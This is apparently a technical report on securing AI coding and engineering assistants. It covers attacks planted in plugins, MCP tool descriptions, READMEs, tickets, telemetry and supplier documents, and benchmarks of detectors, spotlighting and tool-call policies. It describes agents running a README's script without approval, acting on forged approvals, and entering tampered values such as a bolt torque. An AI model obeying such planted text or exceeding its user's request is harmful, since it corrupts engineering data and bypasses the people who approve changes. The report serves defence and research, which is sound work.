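Fingerprints, or hashes, show whether anything has changed since the last review. Samy describes a specification called Seal that applies hashes to plugins. Once a person has reviewed a plugin, Seal records the hash of every file in it. Before the assistant loads the plugin, the software computes the hashes again and flags or blocks any difference, including an added or missing file. This should catch a swap like the one in Plugin4Shell, because the software checks the files that actually arrived.

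MCP servers need a different fingerprint, one that includes their tool descriptions. PolicyLayer, a vendor of MCP security controls, sensibly recommends pinning each server by the hash of its package, but this would not have caught Invariant's fact-of-the-day server, which could switch descriptions without any change to its code. A company also can't compute the hash of code that runs on someone else's computers. Microsoft's advice covers both cases: record the descriptions, argument forms and permissions when deploying a server, and review any later change before using the tool in sensitive work. The client needs to compare them with the recorded versions at every start and whenever the server announces a change. PolicyLayer likewise recommends that clients ask for approval again instead of silently accepting new descriptions.

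The usual way to get the first set of tool descriptions is to start the server and request them. For a local server, this means running code that nobody has checked yet, so an isolated machine is the right place to do it.

A fingerprint can show that a tool description has changed, but not whether the change is harmful, since suppliers also revise descriptions for legitimate reasons. Someone has to read the new text, because approving every revision unread adds no protection. Reviewers also shouldn't rely on a server's labels, such as "read-only", because these are only its author's claims. The MCP standard requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

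Instruction files in a repository should go through the same review as code, since contributors can propose changes to them in pull requests. NVIDIA also recommends using security software on developers' machines to protect AGENTS.md files from tampering. Some companies will want an alarm when an assistant's configuration changes. Starting the assistant in a project folder, as OpenAI and Anthropic both advise, would have avoided the file in Downloads.

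These checks don't cover ordinary documents. The Hacker News describes an attack that used a README, the introductory file found in nearly every repository. The README recommended a script for security checks, and when a user told a coding agent to test the project's security, the agent ran the script without asking for approval. Claude Code shows a warning when a folder contains certain configuration files, but a README does not trigger it. A company could fingerprint its READMEs as well, but routine edits would change the fingerprints, and many of the repositories an assistant opens come from outside the company.

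## Can an attack corrupt engineering data through tool calls that look normal?

The attacks described so far get an assistant to do something its user never asked for, such as running a pipeline or installing a package. An attacker can also leave the requested task unchanged and alter the data it uses. The assistant then makes the expected tool call on the right record, but with a wrong value. Researchers at Amazon call this task tampering. Several defences that work fairly well against planted instructions are much less effective against it.

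### A hypothetical bolt

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to copy the tightening torque for an M10 bolt from a supplier's document into a requirement. The supplier's signed data sheet gives 50 newton metres (N·m). The copy on a shared drive also has a paragraph that looks like a revision note and gives 70 N·m, but the supplier never issued it. Someone with edit access to the drive added it. The assistant reads both figures, takes the one that seems newer, and calls the tool that updates the requirement.

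The engineer wanted that requirement updated, the tool is the right one, and the value is a number in the right unit. A torque of 70 N·m would be sensible for an M10 bolt of a stronger grade. By a common rule of thumb, the clamping force is roughly the torque divided by 0.2 times the bolt's diameter. That gives 25 kN at 50 N·m and 35 kN at 70 N·m. An M10 bolt in the common 8.8 grade may stretch permanently above about 34 kN.

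The planted note contains no instructions, so software that scans documents for them is unlikely to detect it. A policy check that covers only which tools the assistant may use will allow the call. The call is still unauthorised, because the engineer asked for the supplier's figure and got one planted by an attacker.

If the supplier had put 70 in the signed data sheet, the problem would be different. The supplier is entitled to set that number, so a wrong one would be misinformation, and the assistant could detect it only with evidence from another source.

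### Amazon's task-tampering benchmark

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this distinction in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They count planted text as prompt injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it reads like an instruction. In each of their 90 cases, the user's request names the record or procedure that determines the correct decision. In one, a buyer claims a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record allows $899.99.

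The cases come from three simulated settings: 28 from office work, 31 from a marketplace that resolves disputes, and 31 from DevOps. In the DevOps cases, the assistant maintains an open-source repository and the attacker is an outside contributor. The attacks there include raising someone's permissions, bypassing an approval and changing where a deployment goes.

Within a case, the harmful result stays the same, but the planted text can target the assistant's objective, the rule it applies, the consequences it expects, the actions it thinks are available, its reading of an observation, or its belief about the current state. In the bolt example, an attacker could target the objective by telling the assistant to enter 70, target the state by claiming that 70 is the approved figure, or target the observation by misstating what the printed 50 means.

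The researchers wrote 1,343 single-target attacks and 90 that combined several targets, and ran each once against every pairing of model and defence. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. With no defence, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal) was 17.0%. Rates by model ranged from 11.1% for Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek. DevOps had the highest rate of any setting, at 23.4%.

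The table gives averages across the five models. The last column shows how much ordinary work the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | What it does | All attacks | Objective | Observation | State | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool output as untrusted | 15.6% | 12.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
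| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, isolation only | Detects and removes injected text | 6.6% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Also checks calls against a plan | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Checks calls against a tool policy | 15.4% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |
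| ARGUS | Requires supporting evidence for each change | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.6% | 12.3% | 78.9% |

Removing suspicious text was the best defence that left the assistant usable, but it worked unevenly. In a closer look at two of the models, DRIFT's filter completely removed 78–85% of the attacks on the objective and only 26–34% of those on observations or state. A false fact about a part resembles the true facts around it. The gap persisted when the researchers reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect, and it is too large to put down to chance. (The smaller gap between objective and state attacks with no defence could be chance.)

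Progent's tool policy barely helped. Its 1.6-point improvement over no defence is within the margin of error, and the assistant completed about a fifth fewer tasks. When the same two models did issue a tampered call, Progent blocked 8 of 116. All eight blocks came from rules about a call's arguments, not from rules about which tools the assistant could use. A policy for engineering data therefore has to check the values in a call, and preferably where they came from. CaMeL tracks where values came from and stopped nearly every attack, but it completed only 13% of its tasks, and a system that completes so few would stop most attacks anyway. Zhang and colleagues adapted these defences to their own test setup, so the originals might do better.

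All five models are old, and a current assistant may resist more of these attacks. DRIFT also relies on the assistant's own model to find injected text, so a better model might improve the filter too. Each request in the benchmark names the authoritative source, which makes the attacks harder than they would be in practice, where engineers often leave it out. But each attack also comes with a task that leads the assistant straight to the decision it targets, which makes the attacks easier, since a real attacker can't count on such a task.

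### When the only approval is a sentence in a ticket

A false statement about the current state can also be a false claim that an action has been approved. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a network-operations assistant would act on such a claim. The assistant gets a legitimate task and a piece of operational text, such as a ticket, a log or part of a runbook (a team's written operating procedure). It then picks one of six simulated tools. Four perform low-risk actions, such as fetching logs or opening a ticket, one reads the sensitive map of the internal network, and one changes the configuration.

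The benchmark has 130 scenarios, of which forty are ordinary work. Forty contain weak attacks, which bluntly tell the assistant to ignore policy, and forty contain strong attacks, which imitate authority with a fake manager's approval, vendor notice or runbook update. In the last ten, a configuration change really is approved, so a defence that blocks everything can't score well. The tested models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models that run on local hardware. The table shows how often they ended up taking an unsafe action across 240 attack runs (238 for the safety prompt, because two outputs were unusable).

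| Setting | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
| The same, repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second model call judges the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Configuration tool always blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
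| Check against the change record | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attacks that claimed false authority worked better than those that gave blunt orders against every defence that relied on a model's judgement. The safety instructions also did not work consistently across models. With them in place, Llama took an unsafe action in 3.8% of attacks and Qwen in 63.8%. Blocking the configuration tool stopped all 30 legitimate changes (ten scenarios on three models). It also failed to prevent any of the 12 attacks that sought the network map.

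The last defence checks the change against a separate record that the attacker can't edit, instead of relying on the ticket. The change goes ahead only if the record shows an approval, an open maintenance window and a change number, and the tool, device and exact configuration all match the record. All 30 legitimate changes passed. In a separate test of the rule itself, it blocked 90 requests with something wrong in the record and allowed ten valid ones.

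The zero in the table is close to guaranteed, because no attack scenario had a matching approval and the check is ordinary code. The check also let legitimate work through, which is the more informative result. The 82.5% is a poor guide to today's assistants because it comes from small, old models making a single decision, but the principle behind the check applies to any model. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, likewise concludes that tickets and runbooks must not directly authorise privileged actions.

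Because the check compares the exact configuration, it would also catch a value that someone changed after approval, but not a wrong value that was already there when a person approved the configuration.

Attackers can also fake measurements. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed this with agents that read a system's telemetry (its logs, metrics and traces) and repair faults. An outsider sends requests that leave misleading entries in the telemetry, and the agent then tries to repair a fault that doesn't exist. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, gives the example of an agent downgrading a software package to a version with a known weakness. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), cleaning the telemetry with a structure-aware tool blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.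 Such cleaning is probably easier for logs, whose fields have a known form, than for a supplier's document.

### Evidence for design and control systems

Assistants can reach this kind of data through the Onshape and Teamcenter products described earlier, and through other MCP servers. burhop's *Do You Work in Product Development or Manufacturing?* lists servers that produce cutting instructions for machine tools and one that connects a model to Siemens' plant-control software. The essay is an overview and reports no tests. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) points out that a manipulated recommendation in a plant could disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller.

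The closest thing to an attack test on a control system is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a nuclear control room staffed by five AI operators, all running on the same model. Attackers could send up to ten messages in a session through four channels, one of which carried forged vendor advisories and draft changes to procedures. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of its six critical safety functions. When the researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against each of four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. In a larger run with fresh attacks for each model, 37.5% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini. Many of these attacks relied on impersonation or urgency, so the results don't isolate the effect of false data. The simulator is also too abstract to represent how a real reactor would behave.

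None of these benchmarks tests a design or product-lifecycle assistant. Neither the benchmarks nor the product announcements document a real incident in which an attacker changed a drawing, a parts list or a plant setting through an AI assistant. The lack of documented incidents is weak reassurance, because a wrong torque value looks like a typing error and a company that found one would have little reason to suspect an attack.

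Governments have treated the risk as real anyway. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners from six other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment and lists the bypassing of safety processes among the risks. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* adds that secure deployment includes defending against prompt injection and building in failsafes.

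### Using engineering change control as a defence

Engineering companies already have ways to catch wrong numbers, because people mistype them too. Under change control, a released drawing or requirement belongs to an approved baseline, a frozen version that nobody edits directly. Anyone who wants to change it submits a proposal showing the old and new values, and someone else approves it. If the assistant can only submit proposals, the planted torque appears as a change from 50 to 70, and a reviewer can ask for the reason. This helps less the first time someone enters a value, because there is no old figure to compare it with.

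The reviewer has to check the requirement against the signed data sheet, because someone who uses the copy on the shared drive will find the same false note and may well agree with it. An AI reviewer can be misled too. In one configuration of the control-room test, adding an AI safety adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The adviser ran on the same model as the operators, and the Claude version approved many impostors' requests that the GPT version vetoed. Lee and colleagues caution that differences this large need to be replicated. In the replay, a third of the attacks succeeded against at least one of the four models and none succeeded against all four, so a reviewer built on a different model from the operators would probably be more useful.

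It is safer still to keep the value from passing through the model at all. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a GE Vernova assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants trace the causes of alarms. In the first prototype, a model read the control logic from a 6,979-page PDF, and only about half of the connections it extracted were correct, even without an attack. The team then learned that the engineering software could export the same information as structured data, which ordinary code loads in under ten seconds. The model now interprets the question and explains the answer, but it can't alter the retrieved records that the engineer sees beside its explanation. The team rebuilds the data from a new export after each configuration change, and the assistant has read-only access to the plant.

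The bolt's torque could be handled the same way. The assistant would find the right part, and ordinary software would copy the torque from the supplier's signed data. A digital signature shows only that nobody has altered the data since the supplier signed it, so a supplier's own mistake would still get through.

Where a supplier offers only documents, it helps to tell the assistant which source takes precedence. When Zhang and colleagues added a prompt naming the authoritative sources in each setting, the average attack success rate fell from 17.0% to 8.9%, and the assistant still completed 99.3% of its ordinary tasks. They warn that these results may overstate the method's benefit, because they built the benchmark on the same ranking of sources.

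Value ranges catch a different set of errors. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an assistant for an industrial air-drying plant that can change settings in only one way. Software checks each new value against absolute limits, a maximum step, and hourly and cumulative limits, and enforces a wait between changes. Without the cumulative limit, an attacker could reach a bad setting through small, acceptable steps. The software then writes the value, reads it back and records the command. For the bolt, a range wide enough for every grade of M10 would accept 70, so the range has to depend on the grade. The software should take the grade from the approved parts list, because an attacker who can edit the supplier's document can also change the grade in it.

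Simulation can catch a value that is within range but wrong for the design. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that proposes repairs to an electricity grid. Software checks each proposal, applies it to a model of the grid and calculates whether voltages and line loads stay within limits. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) describes a design agent that can request a similar simulation of how a part behaves under load, but doesn't have to. To protect against tampering, the simulation would have to be compulsory and use limits from the approved baseline.

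All of these controls take time, so companies usually apply the full process only to released data. Drafts, tickets and meeting notes are mostly not covered, and engineers copy numbers from them every day. An assistant that can edit these freely can still enter a wrong torque value that someone later copies and submits under their own name.

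## How well can software detect injected instructions before the assistant acts on them?

A company can run software over a ticket, log or document before its assistant reads it. The software either looks for planted instructions, so that it can block or delete them, or marks the text as untrusted and relies on the model to treat it that way. These are the easiest defences to install because neither requires a new model. The best detectors catch most attacks in public test sets, but real attacks are so rare that even with a good detector, most alarms will be false.

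### Four ways to screen text

Pattern rules, the simplest method, search for fixed phrases or structures. They are fast and need no model. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a current set, which removes text that imitates a change of speaker, talks to the agent about its task or dictates a tool call. One of these rules looks for the template that a benchmark uses for its attacks, so a good score on that benchmark would be weak evidence that the rules catch attacks written differently.

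A classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the software blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts flagged at the same threshold.

A company can also use a second language model to check a text for injections or to return a copy with them removed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example of removal in which the model deletes injected instructions unrelated to the user's task. The second model also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool it too.

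Spotlighting, which Microsoft used in parts of its Azure DevOps server, marks untrusted text without checking it for injected instructions. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the assistant's standing instructions tell the model that tool results will appear between two markers and that it must not follow instructions found there. Software then wraps every result in those markers. Spotlighting does not alert anyone to an attack.

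### How much classifiers catch

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an assistant receives from its tools. Two test sets came from simulated settings: AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking, travel and team chat, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran each task's correct tool calls with clean data and again with planted attacks, and labelled a result as injected if it differed between the two runs. A third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers.

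The table shows six of the classifiers. For the catch rates, Liu set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test set. The last column shows how many AgentDojo tasks false alarms would have stopped at the default threshold.

| Classifier | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
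| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and close to the worst on AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples. Its training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. This didn't help, as PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those instructions and 55.8% of the rest. Horizon-Labs was trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test sets. Good results on emails alone are weak evidence that a detector will protect an assistant that reads build logs.

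PIGuard's performance also depends heavily on the threshold. At its default setting, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but flagged 20.0% of the harmless results. It gave a score of 1.00 to one of these harmless results, a banking tool's confirmation that a password had been updated. When the threshold was raised so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the attacks.

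Detectors do worst when an attack contains no obvious instruction, as with the false torque note in the bolt example. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that detectors caught only 0–8% of some attacks that lacked explicit instructions or buried them in other text.

Large general-purpose models can also act as detectors. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested them on 18,350 web pages. Half the pages contained an injection, usually one found on a live website. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14–15% of the clean pages and Claude Opus 5.5 about 4–5%. Their accuracy figures imply that GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of the attacks and Opus 5.5 nearly 80%. A much smaller classifier the researchers trained caught 92–98% and flagged 1.4–7.4% of the clean pages, depending on the page format. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, against $19–181 for the large models. But its training pages came from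 the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage similar to PIGuard's on BIPIA.

The same tests give good reason to make detection a separate step. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection on a page while working on a task, the same model flagged that page as an attack when asked only to classify it.

### Why engineering text sets off alarms

Runbooks contain steps such as restarting a service, build files are largely lists of commands, and tickets contain requests for changes. A detector that looks for instructions will find many legitimate ones in all of them.

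In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they excluded text from repository owners and AI review tools, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Of the false alarms, 53 were ordinary English that happened to match, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of software meant to detect or clean up such input. A company's security team would often trigger false alarms of the last two kinds.

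Trained classifiers have similar trouble with technical documents. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README excerpts, mainly because of their tables, badges and links. Removing the formatting reduced this to 5.6%. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on 1,500 harmless skill files for coding agents. ClawVet flagged 50.4% of them and SkillScanner flagged 17.4%. SkillGate's own tool flagged 1.13%, mostly because of encoded text in code examples and API documentation. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reported a 5.7% false-positive rate for a set of combined defences, and most of the errors involved passages such as documentation of system commands.

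Detectors can also flag harmless text because of its vocabulary or language. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite detector flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts containing one word common in attacks and 10.62% of those containing three. *AgentShield* (2026) found that a ProtectAI classifier flagged nearly every Kurdish or Arabic text it received, whether or not it was an attack.

The same instruction can be legitimate or hostile depending on who wrote it, so a detector that understands text better doesn't fully solve this problem. Nakibly and Babo also used two OpenAI models in sequence to classify text that GitHub hides from human readers. After they removed text copied from the projects' own templates, 1,019 items were still labelled "attack". Manual review confirmed 32 of them. Another 101 were instructions or markers that projects had written for their own agents, a practice that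 grew fivefold in four months. To recognise these, a detector needs a source label, which records where the text came from and how far the company trusts it. The template check provided some of this information and removed 60% of the items that the two models had kept.

These tests cover GitHub discussions, READMEs and skill files. The rates may be quite different for a company's runbooks and build logs. The company can find out by running a detector over last month's records, nearly all of which will be harmless.

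### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant reads 1,000,000 records and ten of them contain injected instructions. A detector that catches 90% of attacks would find nine. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless records, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Reviewing every alarm at five minutes each would take about 84 hours.

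| False-positive rate | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

At the 0.1% rate, catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting false positives tenfold while still catching nine would raise it to 8%.

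The hypothetical detector is also better than most real ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the example, no classifier in Liu's comparison caught 90% of the AgentDojo attacks. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo results at its default threshold, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 0.9% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A company would need about 3,000 harmless records without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

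Attacks on GitHub are much rarer than one in 100,000. Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks in 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. At that rate, the detector from the example would raise roughly 3,700 false alarms for every attack it caught. The count leaves out attacks in visible text, so the true rate is higher. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to six technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, so a famous open-source project has more reason to investigate its alarms than a small firm with a private issue tracker.

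Web pages seem to carry more injections. Chen and colleagues' *BrowseSafe++* drew on about 1.1 million distinct pages that a deployed browser agent had read and a classifier or keyword rule had marked as suspicious. A vote among three large models confirmed injections in 5.3% of them.

False alarms also add up within a task. If an assistant reads 20 records and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless tasks will hit at least one. With a 0.1% chance, about 2% will.

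### The cost of deleting instructions

Some tools remove the suspicious part of a text and let the assistant read the rest. *PISanitizer* (2025) tested one on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 3%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 82% to 71%. The researchers examined 13 tasks that the tool had disrupted, and 11 depended on a harmless instruction in the text. An engineering assistant following a runbook would often face this problem.

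Blocking a whole tool result is more disruptive. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compared a classifier with spotlighting on three models. The classifier cut attack success from 22–30% to 4–6%, but Qwen3-32B then completed only 37.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 83.5%. With spotlighting, Qwen3-32B completed 80.4% of those tasks, but 13–25% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model.

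Hidden text is an exception because deleting it does little harm. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but none worked after the researchers stripped out the HTML comments. About 3.4% of the items in their study contained hidden text, so alerting someone to every case would be useless, but software can remove the comments without involving anyone. Projects that coordinate their own agents through hidden comments would have to exempt those comments or find another channel.

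### Spotlighting depends on the model

Spotlighting's results vary widely. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, reported that it cut attack success on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%. *AgentShield* tested only the version that puts markers around each tool result. It found inconsistent effects on newer models that call tools, and in one case spotlighting made attacks more successful.

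Nobody can guarantee the benefit of spotlighting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that for any marking that keeps different texts distinct, there could be a model that reacts to the marked text exactly as it would to the original. Whether a real model respects the marks depends on its training, so a team has to test spotlighting on its own model and again whenever that model changes.

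The wording of the agent's own instructions also affects how well it resists attacks. *CARI* (2026) tested coding agents with attacks planted in the output of failing software tests. When the agents' instructions included only a general warning about misleading tool output, 94.7% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detailed list of restricted actions reduced this to 6.0%, but the agent's score on similar legitimate requests dropped from 100% to 60.7%. With GPT-5.4-mini, the stricter wording cut that score from 88.7% to 20.7%.

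### Attackers who adapt, and combined defences

Adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defence, have defeated most of the published detectors tested against them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used such attacks to fully or substantially break 12 well-known defences of various kinds.

Defences may still give some protection against attacks that have been repeatedly revised. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line tasks with attacks that software had revised for up to 12 rounds. Without a defence, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. Spotlighting reduced this to 37.8%, PromptArmor (which uses a model to find and remove injections) to 35.6%, and DataSentinel (a model trained to detect injections) to 28.9%. There were only 45 attacks, so the order of the three defences could easily be due to chance.

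Many attackers won't go to this trouble, as defenders of detectors point out, but a good model is also most likely to ignore the crudest attacks by itself. Four of the five models in the GitHub replay carried out none of the attacks. Defenders also argue that an alarm can still be useful to other defences. A detector probably adds most where a team uses a small, cheap model to sort incoming tickets.

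In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences work better together. They ran 13 defences alone and in ordered combinations on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacked runs for each set-up. Of the defences in the table, Delimiters puts markers around each tool result, while Spotlighting adds a marker after every word. CommandSans deletes text that looks like a command. ToolFilter limits which tools the assistant can use, and TaskShield checks each proposed call.

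| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 65.0% | 37.5% |
| Spotlighting | 2.5% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| CommandSans | 8.8% | 72.5% | 58.8% |
| PromptArmor | 9.2% | 72.5% | 62.1% |
| Delimiters | 11.2% | 92.5% | 48.3% |
| ToolFilter | 4.2% | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
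| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.1% |

PIGuard stopped most of the attacks, but the assistant completed far fewer of its users' tasks with it running. If a company blocks every flagged text, anyone who can write in a ticket can keep the assistant from working on that ticket by adding text that gets flagged.

The four-part combination looks perfectly secure only because the assistant completed just two of the 40 ordinary tasks. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failures to defences interfering with one another. For example, spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID number, so the assistant asked for a file that didn't exist. Exempting ID numbers from marking fixed that error. A separate repair, which tracked where cleaned text had come from, raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 5% to 35%.

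Delimiters and ToolFilter did much better as a pair, though it was partly luck that the pair disrupted so little ordinary work. In a test with twice as many tasks, the assistant completed 70.0% with the pair and 78.8% with no defence, and on two other models the gap was 15 percentage points. The researchers also wrote attacks tailored to each combination. Attacks tailored to the pair succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 18% without any defence, and those tailored to the four-part version succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 14%.

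Most pairs of defences gained very little. When both defences worked on text, the attack success rate was on average only 0.3 percentage points lower than with the better defence alone, and the assistant's completion rate for ordinary tasks was about 20 percentage points lower than with the less disruptive one alone. The successful pair didn't include a detector. These results give little support for adding more text filters, but they don't refute the claim that warnings help other defences, because the defences in these pairs passed on only altered text or a decision to block.

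A warning could instead let the assistant read the flagged ticket in full but require a person's approval before it changes anything for the rest of the session. A false alarm would then add one confirmation, or none if the assistant was only answering a question. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested a related design that combined an input filter with checks on each tool call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it stopped every attack in their benchmark and interrupted 1% of 899 harmless tool calls, although they had built it for that benchmark. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from four other countries, recommends prompt-injection filters but says that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks, and advises companies not to rely on a single mechanism.

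## How can a system decide whether a proposed tool call is authorised?

A policy check on a proposed tool call has to determine whether the user asked for this call, with these arguments, and whether the company permits it. Unlike the detectors in the previous section, it doesn't have to recognise an attack. The check is easier if the assistant's credentials allow little.

### What permissions can and can't do

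Many assistants use the account of whoever is running them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent missing from a central register. The company can then give the assistant fewer rights than the developer has, and the logs show whether the assistant or the developer took an action.

A separate identity can backfire if it has too much access. The same guidance describes a procurement agent with broad rights over finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in its workflow can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions. An assistant that serves a whole engineering department carries the same risk. It is safer to allow a call only when both the assistant and the person it works for have permission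 to make it.

The Azure DevOps attack showed that a review assistant needs access to only one project. Its other tools can stay read-only or switched off until a task requires them. Companies can't count on MCP servers to enforce these limits. The NSA found that many implementations have no authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish reading a record from creating, changing or deleting one. In those cases, the limits have to be set on the account or token that the server uses.

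Tokens should also expire quickly, which MCP does not require. If a token lasts for only one review, someone who steals it cannot use it the next day, but it can still be misused during the review. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, suggests granting a permission when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, although this is awkward for recurring jobs. The software should also check permissions at every call, because a system that checks only at startup can keep relying on an outdated permission.

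Permission checks don't stop an attack when the user is allowed to do what the attacker wants. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to review pull request 312, post its comments there, and request a second review from the owner of the payments module, whom the assistant has to look up. The contributor who wrote the pull request's description has planted an instruction in it to approve the pull request. The description also falsely says that the module now belongs to a colleague, whose account the contributor has taken over.

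The assistant might now propose to post the comments, approve the pull request, and request a second review from the false owner. The developer's credentials allow all three calls, but only posting the comments is authorised. The company could, and probably should, withdraw the assistant's right to approve code, but it can't withdraw the right to request reviews because the developer wants the assistant to request them.

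### Fixed rules on tools, targets and arguments

The company can write rules for code reviews, and ordinary software can apply them to every tool call. The assistant may read the project, post comments and request reviewers, but it may not approve or merge changes or run a pipeline. It may write only to pull request 312. Any reviewer it requests must appear in the project's ownership file, which the software reads from the main branch because the pull request could alter the file.

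These rules stop both bad calls. Without the rule about the ownership file, the request to the false owner would get through, since the tool and the target are both correct. Progent's tool policies showed this weakness on Amazon's task-tampering benchmark.

Progent did better against attacks that try to add a call. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to keep rewriting attacks according to which ones succeeded. Five defences, including Progent, had stopped nearly all of the benchmark's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent.

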